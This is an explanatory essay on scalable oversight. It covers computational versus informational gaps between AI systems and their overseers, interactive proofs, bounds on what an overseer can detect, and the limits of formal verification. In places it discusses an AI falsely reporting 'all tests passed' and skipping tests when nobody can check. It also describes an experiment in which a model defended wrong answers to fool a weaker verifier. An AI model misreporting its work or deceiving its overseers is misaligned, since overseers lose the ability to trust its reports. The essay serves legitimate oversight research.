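# Informational and computational gaps between AI systems and their overseers

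## Two reasons an overseer cannot check an AI's claim

People increasingly give AI systems work that they cannot easily check, such as drafting a long contract or rewriting a large program. When the system reports that the contract is sound or that the program works, an overseer has to decide whether to accept the report. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI system that people already trust. Research on *scalable oversight* aims to make the overseer's decisions reliable without having an expert redo all the work.

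An overseer may be unable to check an AI's claim because it lacks the time or skill to work out the answer, or because it lacks facts that the AI has. Much of the theory of oversight comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory different problems require. Complexity theorists have strong results on how a checker with limited time can supervise a much faster worker. Lacking facts is a different problem, as a small example shows.

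### A delivery route

An AI plans a delivery round with 30 stops and claims that the driving takes under eight hours. The overseer has a table, which it trusts, of travel times between every two of the 31 places (the depot and the 30 stops). The table has 930 entries if travel times can differ by direction.

An overseer given only the claim would have to search for a fast enough order itself. There are 30! possible orders, about 2.65 × 10³², and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about eight quadrillion years. A method from 1962 that records the best partial routes needs only roughly 30² × 2³⁰ steps, about a trillion, which is manageable. But at 60 stops the same method needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

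Checking takes far less computation. If the AI gives the overseer its order of stops, the overseer confirms that each stop appears once, looks up the 31 legs in the table and adds them. If the total is, say, 7 hours 40 minutes, the claim holds, and the overseer has confirmed it with a page of arithmetic and without trusting the AI. The list of stops is a *certificate*, a message that lets someone confirm a claim faster than they could work it out themselves.

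Now suppose that the leg between the 17th and 18th stops crosses a bridge that closed yesterday. The AI has read the closure notice, but the overseer's table is from last week and gives 12 minutes for that leg. The detour takes 45 minutes, so the true driving time is 8 hours 13 minutes and the claim is false. The overseer's sum still comes to 7 hours 40 minutes. Neither more careful addition nor a faster computer would reveal the closure, because last week's table would be the same if the bridge had stayed open.

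### The unlimited-time test

While the bridge was open, the overseer faced only a *computational gap*, because it had all the relevant facts but not the time or skill to derive the answer from them. The closure created an *informational gap*, because the overseer's evidence is now consistent with the claim being true or false, however long the overseer thinks.

The working test is whether unlimited thinking time, with no new facts, would settle the question. More formally, let E be everything the overseer can consult. If the claim is true in all the ways the world could be that are consistent with E, or false in all of them, then E contains the answer and the remaining difficulty is computational. If the claim is true in some and false in others, E does not contain the answer. "Consistent with" has to mean something like "reasonably likely given", since a sceptic can always imagine that someone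 forged the table. There are other doubts about how sharp the test is, but it is sharp enough for most practical cases.

Cryptographers have used the same distinction since the 1940s. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* separates "theoretical secrecy", where the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", where the work needed to break the cipher protects the message. One of its examples is the simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret key. There are 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. With 50 letters of intercepted text, usually only one English message has any real probability of being the original, so a codebreaker with enough time can find it. If only 15 letters are intercepted, many messages fit about equally well, and extra time doesn't help the codebreaker choose among them. Shannon put the changeover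 at around 30 letters.

He also defined an extreme case, *perfect secrecy*, in which the intercepted text leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. The overseer's table likewise gives no information about yesterday's closure, so the overseer should consider a closure just as likely after reading the table as before.

An AI can also have something its overseer lacks even when there is no informational gap between them. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a LessWrong post, describes an AI that fills in part of a Sudoku grid and should earn a reward if its entries belong to some complete solution. The AI finds a full solution and submits part of it. The overseer is more capable than the AI, but the solutions it finds mostly do not match the AI's entries, so it cannot tell whether they belong to a solution. The gap is computational, because both can see the clues and an overseer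 with unlimited time could try every way of completing the grid. The AI can close the gap by handing over the rest of its solution.

It is less obvious what evidence the AI could give the overseer about the bridge. If it simply reports the closure, the overseer has to decide whether to believe it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a similar situation. The AI has inspected something its human supervisor cannot directly assess, so only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes, while only the human knows what she wants. Tong compares the best policy the two could follow as a team with the behaviour of a human who considers only the present round and relies on her prior expectations. The two differ in cases of avoidable harm, where the AI knows that the action is harmful and shutting it down would help, but the human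 does not step in. Tong attributes the loss to communication about oversight that is not credible. An overseer who sends out the van because bridges rarely close makes the same mistake of relying on prior expectations.

### Six everyday cases

For this test, the overseer's evidence includes any document the overseer could open, even one it has not read, because reading only takes time.

| The AI's claim | Would unlimited time settle it? | Gap |
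|---|---|---|
| This long proof is correct | Yes, if all definitions are included | Computational |
| This large code change is safe to release | Partly | Mixed |
| I ran the tests | No | Informational |
| Nothing in the patient's history rules out this drug | Partly | Mixed |
| This is what the book argues | Yes with a copy of the book, no without one | Depends on access |
| The tank is at 80 °C, according to the sensor | Usually not | Mostly informational |

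A long proof is the clearest example of a computational gap. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the human judge has never seen, with two AIs disputing whether Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The AIs can narrow the dispute to one small inference, and the judge can often check whether its conclusion follows from a few agreed statements without knowing what the technical words mean.

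The claim about tests presents nearly the opposite problem. The sentence "all tests passed" reads the same whether or not the AI ran anything. An overseer who has the code can run the tests to find out whether they pass now, but that would not show whether the AI ran them before making the claim, which matters for judging whether the AI's reports are honest.

With enough time, a reviewer of a code change can work out what every line does. But the reviewer cannot learn from the code how the live servers are set up, or which programs elsewhere in the company rely on a behaviour that the change removes. A doctor with ten minutes and a 900-page file has a computational problem. But if the patient told the AI about a bad reaction during an intake conversation and nobody added it to the file, rereading the file would not help. A sensor reading of 80 °C fits a tank at 80 °C and also a cooler tank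 with a faulty thermometer. If the overseer has readings from neighbouring instruments, comparing the sensor's reading with them is computation and might expose the fault.

Mixed cases cause trouble in practice because an overseer that runs out of time cannot tell which gap prevented it from checking the claim. The doctor who stops reading at page 200 does not know whether the answer was on page 600 or nowhere in the file.

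### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Complexity theorists study checking through *interactive proofs*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a powerful but untrusted *prover* that exchanges messages with a weak *verifier* to try to convince it that a statement is valid. In oversight, the AI is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

A useful procedure needs two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims with high probability if the prover argues for them properly. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover tries. The definitions use probabilities because verifiers often check randomly chosen parts of an argument. If a false claim survives one such check half the time, it survives twenty independent checks less than once in a million.

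Adding up the legs of the delivery route has both properties with certainty, relative to the table. If the table allows a round of under eight hours, the AI can present one and the overseer will accept it. If the table allows none, every possible list either omits a stop or takes eight hours or more. The 12 minutes for the bridge is a *premise*, a statement about the world that the certificate takes as given. Both properties hold whether or not it is true.

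Some questions, such as whether a contract clause is fair, cannot be answered by a formula and depend on human judgment, whose workings a program cannot inspect. Theorists represent such a source as an *oracle*, which can be asked questions but not inspected, and they call each question or fact lookup a *query*. Chen and colleagues give human judgment and an external database such as the web as examples. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) writes the oracle as O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, meaning that each question is encoded as a string of n bits and the oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debating AIs and the judge can all query it. In the theorems the oracle's answers are correct by definition, so a mistaken human judgment or an outdated database entry counts as the truth.

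Theorists count queries to human judgment because people's time is expensive. Chen and colleagues consider an AI that learns to write long legal contracts. Someone has to judge whether every passage is right, and paying a person to read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback costs far too much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, sets the target that the number of queries should stay constant however much computation the task takes. A person would then read no more sentences of a thousand-page contract than of a ten-page one. In the delivery case, a query might be a telephone call to the road authority about one leg. Checking the whole round would take thirty-one calls, but one would be enough if the overseer knew which leg to ask about.

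### Why oversight borrowed from complexity theory

The main attraction was a similarity that Irving and colleagues described in 2018 between two kinds of human supervision and two classes of problems in complexity theory. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks they can judge but not perform, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. Similarly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in that time. Irving and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Learning from human examples corresponds to H answering a question q directly, which gives H(q). Learning from human approval corresponds to the AI searching for a solution x that H only judges, so the question becomes whether there is an x for which H(q, x)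 outputs yes. Debate between two AIs extends the sequence to harder problems. Irving and colleagues gave the AI unlimited computing power so that only the supervision could limit it. They warned that these were "analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to reach the theoretical limits.

The analogy has been useful because it lets people prove things about oversight before the systems exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds such work. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists among its aims finding out when an oversight method is provably impossible and how to bound its error. It also describes scalable oversight as a trusted verifier with limited computation learning to solve tasks through a more powerful, untrusted prover. Computation is the verifier's only limitation in that description. Elsewhere in the agenda, UK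 AISI notes that much alignment work models limited reasoners through computational constraints, and asks what other formalisations might bring.

Some experts in the theory have had reservations about applying it to AI oversight. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, it hoped the famous theorems about proofs might show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. He points out that those theorems start from a precise mathematical statement, and that writing "this AI will do what I want" as such a statement may be most of the problem. Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that the classical results assume a computation fully specified in mathematical terms, and do not automatically carry over once the computation consults an oracle.

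An overseer may also lack the facts needed to check a claim, as the judge did in a small experiment in the 2018 paper. AI systems at the time were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues could not easily test debaters that reasoned better than their judge. Instead, they gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning. Two AI debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when the debaters took turns revealing pixels, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance.

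By the unlimited-time test, this judge mainly lacked facts, and debate helped it a great deal. But debaters could show it only real pixels, even if they chose them to mislead. Irving and colleagues said that debate depends on this, and that two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals it. The overseer with last week's table has the same problem with the bridge. It is still unclear how much the models from complexity theory help an overseer who has unlimited time but is missing a fact.

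## How proofs make up for a shortage of computing time

A verifier that has all the facts can reliably check answers it could never work out itself, even when the prover lies. But in all the methods complexity theorists use for this, the verifier has to do one step alone, using its own copy of the *input*, the data the question is about.

### Short certificates

The delivery round is a problem in NP. An NP problem has a polynomial-time checking procedure R, and the answer for an input x is yes exactly when R accepts (x, w) for some certificate w of polynomial length. Here x is the table of travel times with the eight-hour limit, w is the order of stops, and R adds up the legs.

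*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) uses a similar example, a tour of a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. The prover, who may be lying, supplies the tour (the certificate w), and the verifier checks that every link in it exists in the network (the input x). The network does not come from the prover, who could otherwise add any link the tour needed.

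Suppose the AI claims instead that *no* order of stops takes under eight hours. A list of every order would take far too long to read, and no known kind of certificate for such claims is always short. An interactive proof can let the overseer check them.

### A sum checked by hand

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. According to MIT lecture notes, they wanted to convince a verifier that a statement was true without revealing anything else, and realised that a written proof could not do this. They therefore let the verifier exchange messages with the prover, make random choices and tolerate a tiny chance of error.

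The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, shows how much these changes achieve. The prover claims the value of a long sum, and the verifier checks the claim without adding up the terms. The protocol can be worked through by hand for a sum with two variables.

Let g(x, y) = xy + x, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 3 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. (The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the claim is true.)

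1. The prover adds up over y only, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 3X. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 3. They are 0 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of X. Since 3 × 7 = 21, the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 21.
3. The prover leaves y as an unknown Y and sends g(7, Y), which is 7Y + 7. The verifier checks that the values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 add up to 21. They are 7 and 14.
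4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5. Since 7 × 5 + 7 = 42, the remaining claim is that g(7, 5) = 42.
5. The verifier computes g(7, 5) itself, gets 42, and accepts.

The sum-check protocol saves the verifier nothing on a sum of four terms, but with 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, and the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* describes this as reducing a sum over all the inputs to an evaluation at a single input.

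Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send 3X, because 0 + 3 is not 4, so it has to send a different line, such as 4X. The verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree, since g has degree 1 in each variable. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and 4X and 3X meet only at 0. When the verifier picks 7, the prover has to defend a total of 28, but the true total is 21. It needs a second false line, such as 14Y + 7. When the verifier picks 5, that line gives 77. The verifier computes the true value, 42, and rejects the claim.

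The lying prover escapes only if, in one of the two rounds, the verifier picks the point where the false line meets the true one. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With a prime near 2⁶¹ in place of 101, it is below one in a quintillion. In general, it is at most vd/p for v variables, degree d in each variable and a prime p. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability is small because a nonzero polynomial of low degree rarely equals zero at a random point. The difference between the false line and the true one is such a polynomial.

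The verifier must choose its numbers after the prover has sent its line. A prover that knew the 7 in advance could send 34X + 86. This line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is the correct 21, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and pass.

Before step 5, the verifier has only compared the prover's messages with each other, and a lying prover can keep those consistent. The verifier catches the lie by evaluating g itself. If it had to ask the prover for g(7, 5), the prover would answer 77 and the verifier would accept a false sum. A verifier with the wrong formula for g would also fail, because it would be checking the sum of a different function.

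### From sums to PSPACE

Many questions can be written as sums. If true is 1 and false is 0, "a and b" becomes ab and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The condition "x and not y" then becomes x(1 − y), which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Summing this expression over all settings of the variables counts the settings that satisfy the condition. To show that no delivery order is fast enough, an AI can therefore defend the claim that the sum counting the fast enough orders is 0. At the end, the verifier evaluates a polynomial that it built from its own table of travel times.

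Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A winning strategy needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make, so writing it out would usually take far too long. Such questions alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply". Shamir turned them into alternating sums and products, and kept the degree of the polynomials low so that the prover's messages stay short.

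IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. It can't be larger than PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out how often the best prover would succeed. Every problem in PSPACE also has such a proof, so IP = PSPACE. NP lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger, so conversation and randomness probably let a verifier check far more than written certificates do.

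Shamir placed no limit on the prover's computing power, and an honest prover following his protocol may need exponential time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even when the early protocols are scaled down to easy problems, the prover must do more than polynomial work. An AI that can find the answer to a question may therefore be unable to prove it correct with these protocols.

### Delegating a computation

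In 2008 Goldwasser and colleagues designed a protocol in which an honest prover does only polynomial work and the verifier does far less work than the computation requires. One of their motivating examples is SETI@home, which sent chunks of radio recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a chunk contained nothing, and the project needed a way to check the report without repeating the search.

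Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit of S simple operations arranged in d layers. The verifier starts with the claimed output and works back towards the input. At each layer, it holds a claim about the value, at a single point, of a polynomial that encodes the whole layer. A run of sum-check replaces this with a similar claim about the next layer down. After d layers, the remaining claim is about the input, and the verifier computes that value on its own.

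For an input of length n, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. The savings are large for computations that many processors could finish quickly in parallel, and smaller for long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. The verifier accepts a false claim in a single run with probability at most one half, so it repeats the run to make an error less likely.

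The factor n comes from the time the verifier spends processing the input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the verifier could get its last number from a trusted source, its time would depend only on d and log S. In the favourable cases, the verifier therefore spends nearly all its time on the input. They also describe later research in which the verifier processes a long input once in advance and can then let the prover store it, though the verifier must still have had the true input at some point.

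Das and colleagues extended the method to the rounded arithmetic that programs use for real-valued data, motivated in part by verifiable machine learning. Because of rounding, each check must tolerate small errors, so a dishonest prover can shrink a large error a little in every round. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check on the input, so that a serious error in the output will, with high probability, remain too large to pass. Outputs within a small distance of the exact answer always pass, and outputs beyond a larger distance almost always fail. There is no guarantee for outputs in between.

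When the prover and verifier share the input x, these guarantees are about as strong as an overseer could want. Soundness holds for every false claim about x and every strategy the prover might use, and the small remaining chance of error comes from the verifier's random choices. The overseer doesn't have to assume that the prover is honest, estimate how clever it is or look inside it. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) describes these protocols as letting an untrusted prover guarantee that it did a requested computation correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires that both parties receive x.

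### When the verifier is a person

All these theorems assume a verifier that never makes a mistake. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a forum post that ranks oversight methods by the problems they could solve in theory, models the human overseer as able to reliably solve every polynomial-time problem. A commenter objected that this describes people poorly, because the commenter could solve small cases of an NP-complete problem by hand but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a polynomial-time task. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas a person runs out of attention at some fixed size.

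Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the theory of interactive proofs to account for human mistakes. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, for example that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. She picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the source records. If the schedule has a conflict, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the model replies.

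They combine two bounds:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. In the schedule it is 1 − 1/J.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does carry out the check correctly, whatever the model has written.

Suppose a check is done correctly with probability c, and a false claim passes a correct check with probability at most q. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes each round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once the product of these bounds has fallen to the error rate she can tolerate. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the bound for one round is 0.991, so the product falls below 5% after 332 passed checks.

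A true claim also has to pass all those checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore need a third number, a, the lowest probability that an honest model answers the question adequately. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is (ac)ⁿ. With c = 0.9 and 332 checks, this is below one in a trillion even if the model always answers adequately. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if done without mistakes, would establish whether the claim is true.

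Small checks work better when each one is more likely to catch an error. Suppose the model claims that C is the product of two 20 × 20 matrices A and B. The reviewer can pick a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, a test that a wrong C passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with redoing the whole multiplication, using assumed figures for human reliability. The five tests limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a true claim passes at least 91% of the time, which meets the paper's targets of 5% and 90%. Redoing the multiplication would be exact if the reviewer made no mistakes, but the assumed reviewer gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%, above the target. This result depends on the assumed figures, since the full multiplication also meets both targets if it puts half the assumed load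 on the reviewer's attention.

They write that "each application must supply these guarantees". The structure of a task can often supply q, as the complete list of requirements does. Bounds on people and models are harder to justify, because c has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against a model that words accurate answers to make them hard to check. An average success rate from a user study would not establish that, and nobody has measured how reliable human reviewers are in these checks. The organiser also depends on her records, as the verifier depends on its own g. Zhang and colleagues say that checking a retrieved source does not show that the source is correct.

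In the simulations, one language model gave an answer and defended it, and another, the verifier, accepted it, rejected it or challenged the weakest part. No people took part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
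|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

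In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, and 18 when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model.

These figures show that a weaker model's acceptance can be a useful sign of a right answer on some questions and worthless on harder ones. They don't estimate q, c or a, because the verifier model ran no prescribed checks, had no threshold for accepting, and was tested against only two styles of deception out of the many strategies a prover might use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on the harder questions Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the claims, and so challenged only the parts it partly understood. If so, some of its errors may come from missing facts, which extra rounds of checking would not supply.

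## Why a proof is no better than its unconfirmed premises

A verifier's final check is only as good as the data it uses, so the overseer with last week's table accepts a false claim. The list of stops proves only that the round takes 7 hours 40 minutes if the 31 driving times are right.

An overseer can accept a false claim because the premises are false or because the proof check misses an error. Suppose the premises are false with probability m, and that when they are true the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. The overseer then accepts a false claim with probability at most m + δ. The sum-check protocol can make δ negligible, but if m is 2%, no improvement to the proof can lower this bound below 2%.

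A certificate with more premises is more likely to contain a false one. If each of the 31 driving times has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is about 73%. If one is wrong, the claim may still be true, because the route has 20 minutes to spare, but the certificate no longer proves it.

The overseer could ask the AI about the premises, but there is a limit to what this can achieve, no matter how long the questioning goes on.

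### The two-worlds bound

Take two worlds, one where the AI's claim is true and one where it is false. The overseer has some private evidence, such as complaints from customers, and each piece of evidence may be more likely in one world than in the other. The argument needs two assumptions:

- The AI in the false world can send every message that it would send in the true one.
- The AI's messages do not depend on the overseer's private evidence, except through the questions the overseer asks.

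The overseer can ask any number of questions, choose them at random and compute for as long as it likes. Let a be the chance that it rejects the true claim, and b the chance that it accepts the false one.

Let P₁(e) be the probability of evidence e in the true world and P₀(e) its probability in the false one. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the maximum of |P₁(R) − P₀(R)| over all sets R of possible evidence, which is the most that the probability of any event the overseer might observe differs between the two worlds. TV is 0 if every piece of evidence is equally likely in both worlds, and 1 if the evidence always reveals which world the overseer is in.

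1. Suppose the AI in the false world behaves exactly as it would in the true one. Given the same evidence e, the conversation then goes the same way in both worlds, with the same probabilities. The overseer therefore accepts with the same probability in both. Call this probability f(e).
2. In the true world the overseer accepts with probability 1 − a, which is the average of f(e) weighted by P₁(e). In the false world it accepts with probability b, the average of f(e) weighted by P₀(e).
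3. Subtracting gives 1 − a − b = Σ f(e) × (P₁(e) − P₀(e)), where the sum runs over all possible evidence.
4. Since f(e) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when f(e) is 1 for all evidence that is more likely in the true world and 0 for the rest. It then equals P₁(R) − P₀(R), where R is the set of evidence that is more likely in the true world, and this is at most TV.
5. So 1 − a − b ≤ TV, which means that **a + b ≥ 1 − TV**.

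Because f can be any function, the overseer's computing power makes no difference. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves the same inequality for any test that decides which of two distributions an observation came from. The smallest possible total error is exactly 1 − TV, and an overseer can achieve it without using any of the AI's messages by accepting when its evidence is at least as likely in the true world as in the false one.

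Statisticians use the same reasoning, called Le Cam's two-point method, to show that some quantities cannot be estimated from too little data. As *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains, the method uses two possible values of the quantity that are far apart but produce almost indistinguishable observations. An estimator that was accurate for both values could reliably tell them apart, and the observations are too similar for that.

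In the closed bridge example, suppose the overseer's only evidence is last week's table, which yesterday's closure cannot have changed. Then TV is 0 and a + b is at least 1, so the overseer can do no better than toss a coin. An overseer who accepts every true claim also accepts every false one.

Suppose that a customer near the bridge complains of late parcels on 5% of days when the bridge is open and 15% of days when it is closed, so TV is 0.1. If the overseer wants to reject no more than 5% of true claims (a = 0.05), then b must be at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85, which means it will accept at least 85% of false claims. It can reach this minimum by rejecting the claim whenever the customer complains.

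More evidence of this kind helps a great deal if the AI can't influence it. With 90 such customers who complain independently, the total variation distance rises to about 0.9. An overseer who rejects the claim after nine or more complaints then rejects about 4% of true claims and accepts about 6% of false ones. If the customers all complain because they read the same traffic website, their complaints provide little more evidence than one customer's would.

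The bound doesn't depend on how often the false world occurs. If bridges close one day in a thousand, an overseer who accepts every route will rarely be wrong. But the overseer can't count on the false world being rare when the AI's own conduct determines whether its claim is true, as with a claim to have run some tests. If the AI skips the tests whenever nobody can find out, the false world will be common.

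### Evidence that an AI cannot copy

To get past the bound, an overseer needs either something that an AI in the false world can't produce or observations of its own that differ between the worlds. Each kind of evidence in the table replaces the original premise with one that is usually easier to believe.

| Evidence | Example | What it certifies | What the overseer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
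| A signature the AI cannot forge | The road authority signs "bridge open at 8 a.m. today" | Someone with the authority's key signed those words | The authority was right, and nobody else has its key |
| A physical sample | An AI says a batch of medicine is pure and has a vial delivered | What the vial contains, within the accuracy of the test | The vial came from that batch and is typical of it |
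| A secret that only the true world contains | The AI gives the code on this morning's toll ticket, which the overseer checks with the toll company | Someone got hold of a ticket | The company issues tickets only to vehicles that cross |
| A report from an independent party | A driver says she crossed the bridge today | That the driver said so | She is honest and did not get the story from the AI |

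A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key that only they should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. As far as cryptographers know, forging a signature without the secret key would take an impossible amount of computing. This limit on the AI's computing power helps an overseer who lacks facts.

A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. The bound can be adapted to allow for mistaken signers. Suppose the road authority wrongly signs an "open" notice on a fraction s of the days when the bridge is closed, and this fraction doesn't depend on the overseer's private evidence. On those days the AI can hold the same conversation it would hold in the true world, and the earlier argument applies. So b is at least s × (1 − a − TV). With s = 2%, a = 0.05 and TV = 0.1, the minimum value of b falls from 85% to 1.7%.

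An AI that can choose its source is more likely to find a false notice. If ten road agencies each make this mistake independently on 2% of closure days, the AI will find at least one false notice on about 18% of those days. The overseer should therefore decide in advance whose signature it will accept. The signed text also needs a date, since otherwise the AI could present last month's notice as current.

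The assumption about private evidence fails in the third row of the table. The overseer can get the right code from the toll company, and an AI whose van has crossed the bridge can send a matching message. An AI in the false world would have to guess the code.

Each of these measures takes resources, and so does sending someone to look at the bridge. An overseer who can make only a few such checks has to choose which premises to check.

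### Software proved correct against a model

Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, which is known as *formal verification*, but they have argued for decades about the unconfirmed premises of such proofs. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) argued that these proofs are possible for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which he called causal models of those structures. A program runs on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

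*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that published the article, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. He agrees that proofs about the real world are really proofs about models of it. Programmers usually assume, for example, that the compiler works and that no component will overheat or melt. He thinks every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not necessarily by formal verification.

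One of Paulson's examples is seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions have all been formally verified. Its developers still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, and how long operations take. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what they intended, because a proof cannot show that the specification is right. Researchers have found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler, but in its unverified parts. He says the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code.

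I think the best answer to Fetzer is that a proof with unconfirmed premises still gives an overseer a short list of places where an error could remain, and testers can concentrate on those.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A similar argument has started over AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. By definition, though, the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model".

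Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a proof about a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer people to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from, and that accurate data about the world would be very hard to obtain even if they did. Dickson therefore recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

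The proposal offers a partial answer. The world model need not be complete, and where possible it should be *conservative*, meaning it should allow for more than is likely to happen. In the delivery case, the AI could be required to prove that the round takes under eight hours even if any one leg takes 33 minutes longer than the table lists. A route that takes 7 hours 20 minutes by the table would pass, and the proof would still hold if the bridge closed, which adds exactly 33 minutes.

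The 7 hour 40 minute route would fail this test even on days when the bridge is open, so the overseer gains safety but rejects some true claims. The test also still relies on the premise that at most one leg is delayed, and by at most 33 minutes. That premise is much easier to believe than 31 exact driving times, so I think conservative modelling is worthwhile where people know roughly what can go wrong.

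A proof helps less with things that nobody thought to include in its model. In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack because its signals were bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. A proof that the software correctly identified every object in a model without a moon would have been valid, but the radar would still have raised the alarm.

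### The oracle problem of blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each computer checks new entries against the rules, so nobody has to trust whoever submitted them. Some blockchains run *smart contracts*, programs that move money automatically. An insurance contract might pay a farmer if less than 10 mm of rain falls in June. All the computers can rerun the program and confirm that a reading of 8 mm triggers the payment, but they cannot check how much rain fell.

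An outside service has to supply the rainfall reading. Blockchain developers call this service an oracle, and they call the difficulty of trusting it the *oracle problem*. Unlike the oracles of complexity theory, a rainfall service can be wrong or hacked, and its operators can be bribed.

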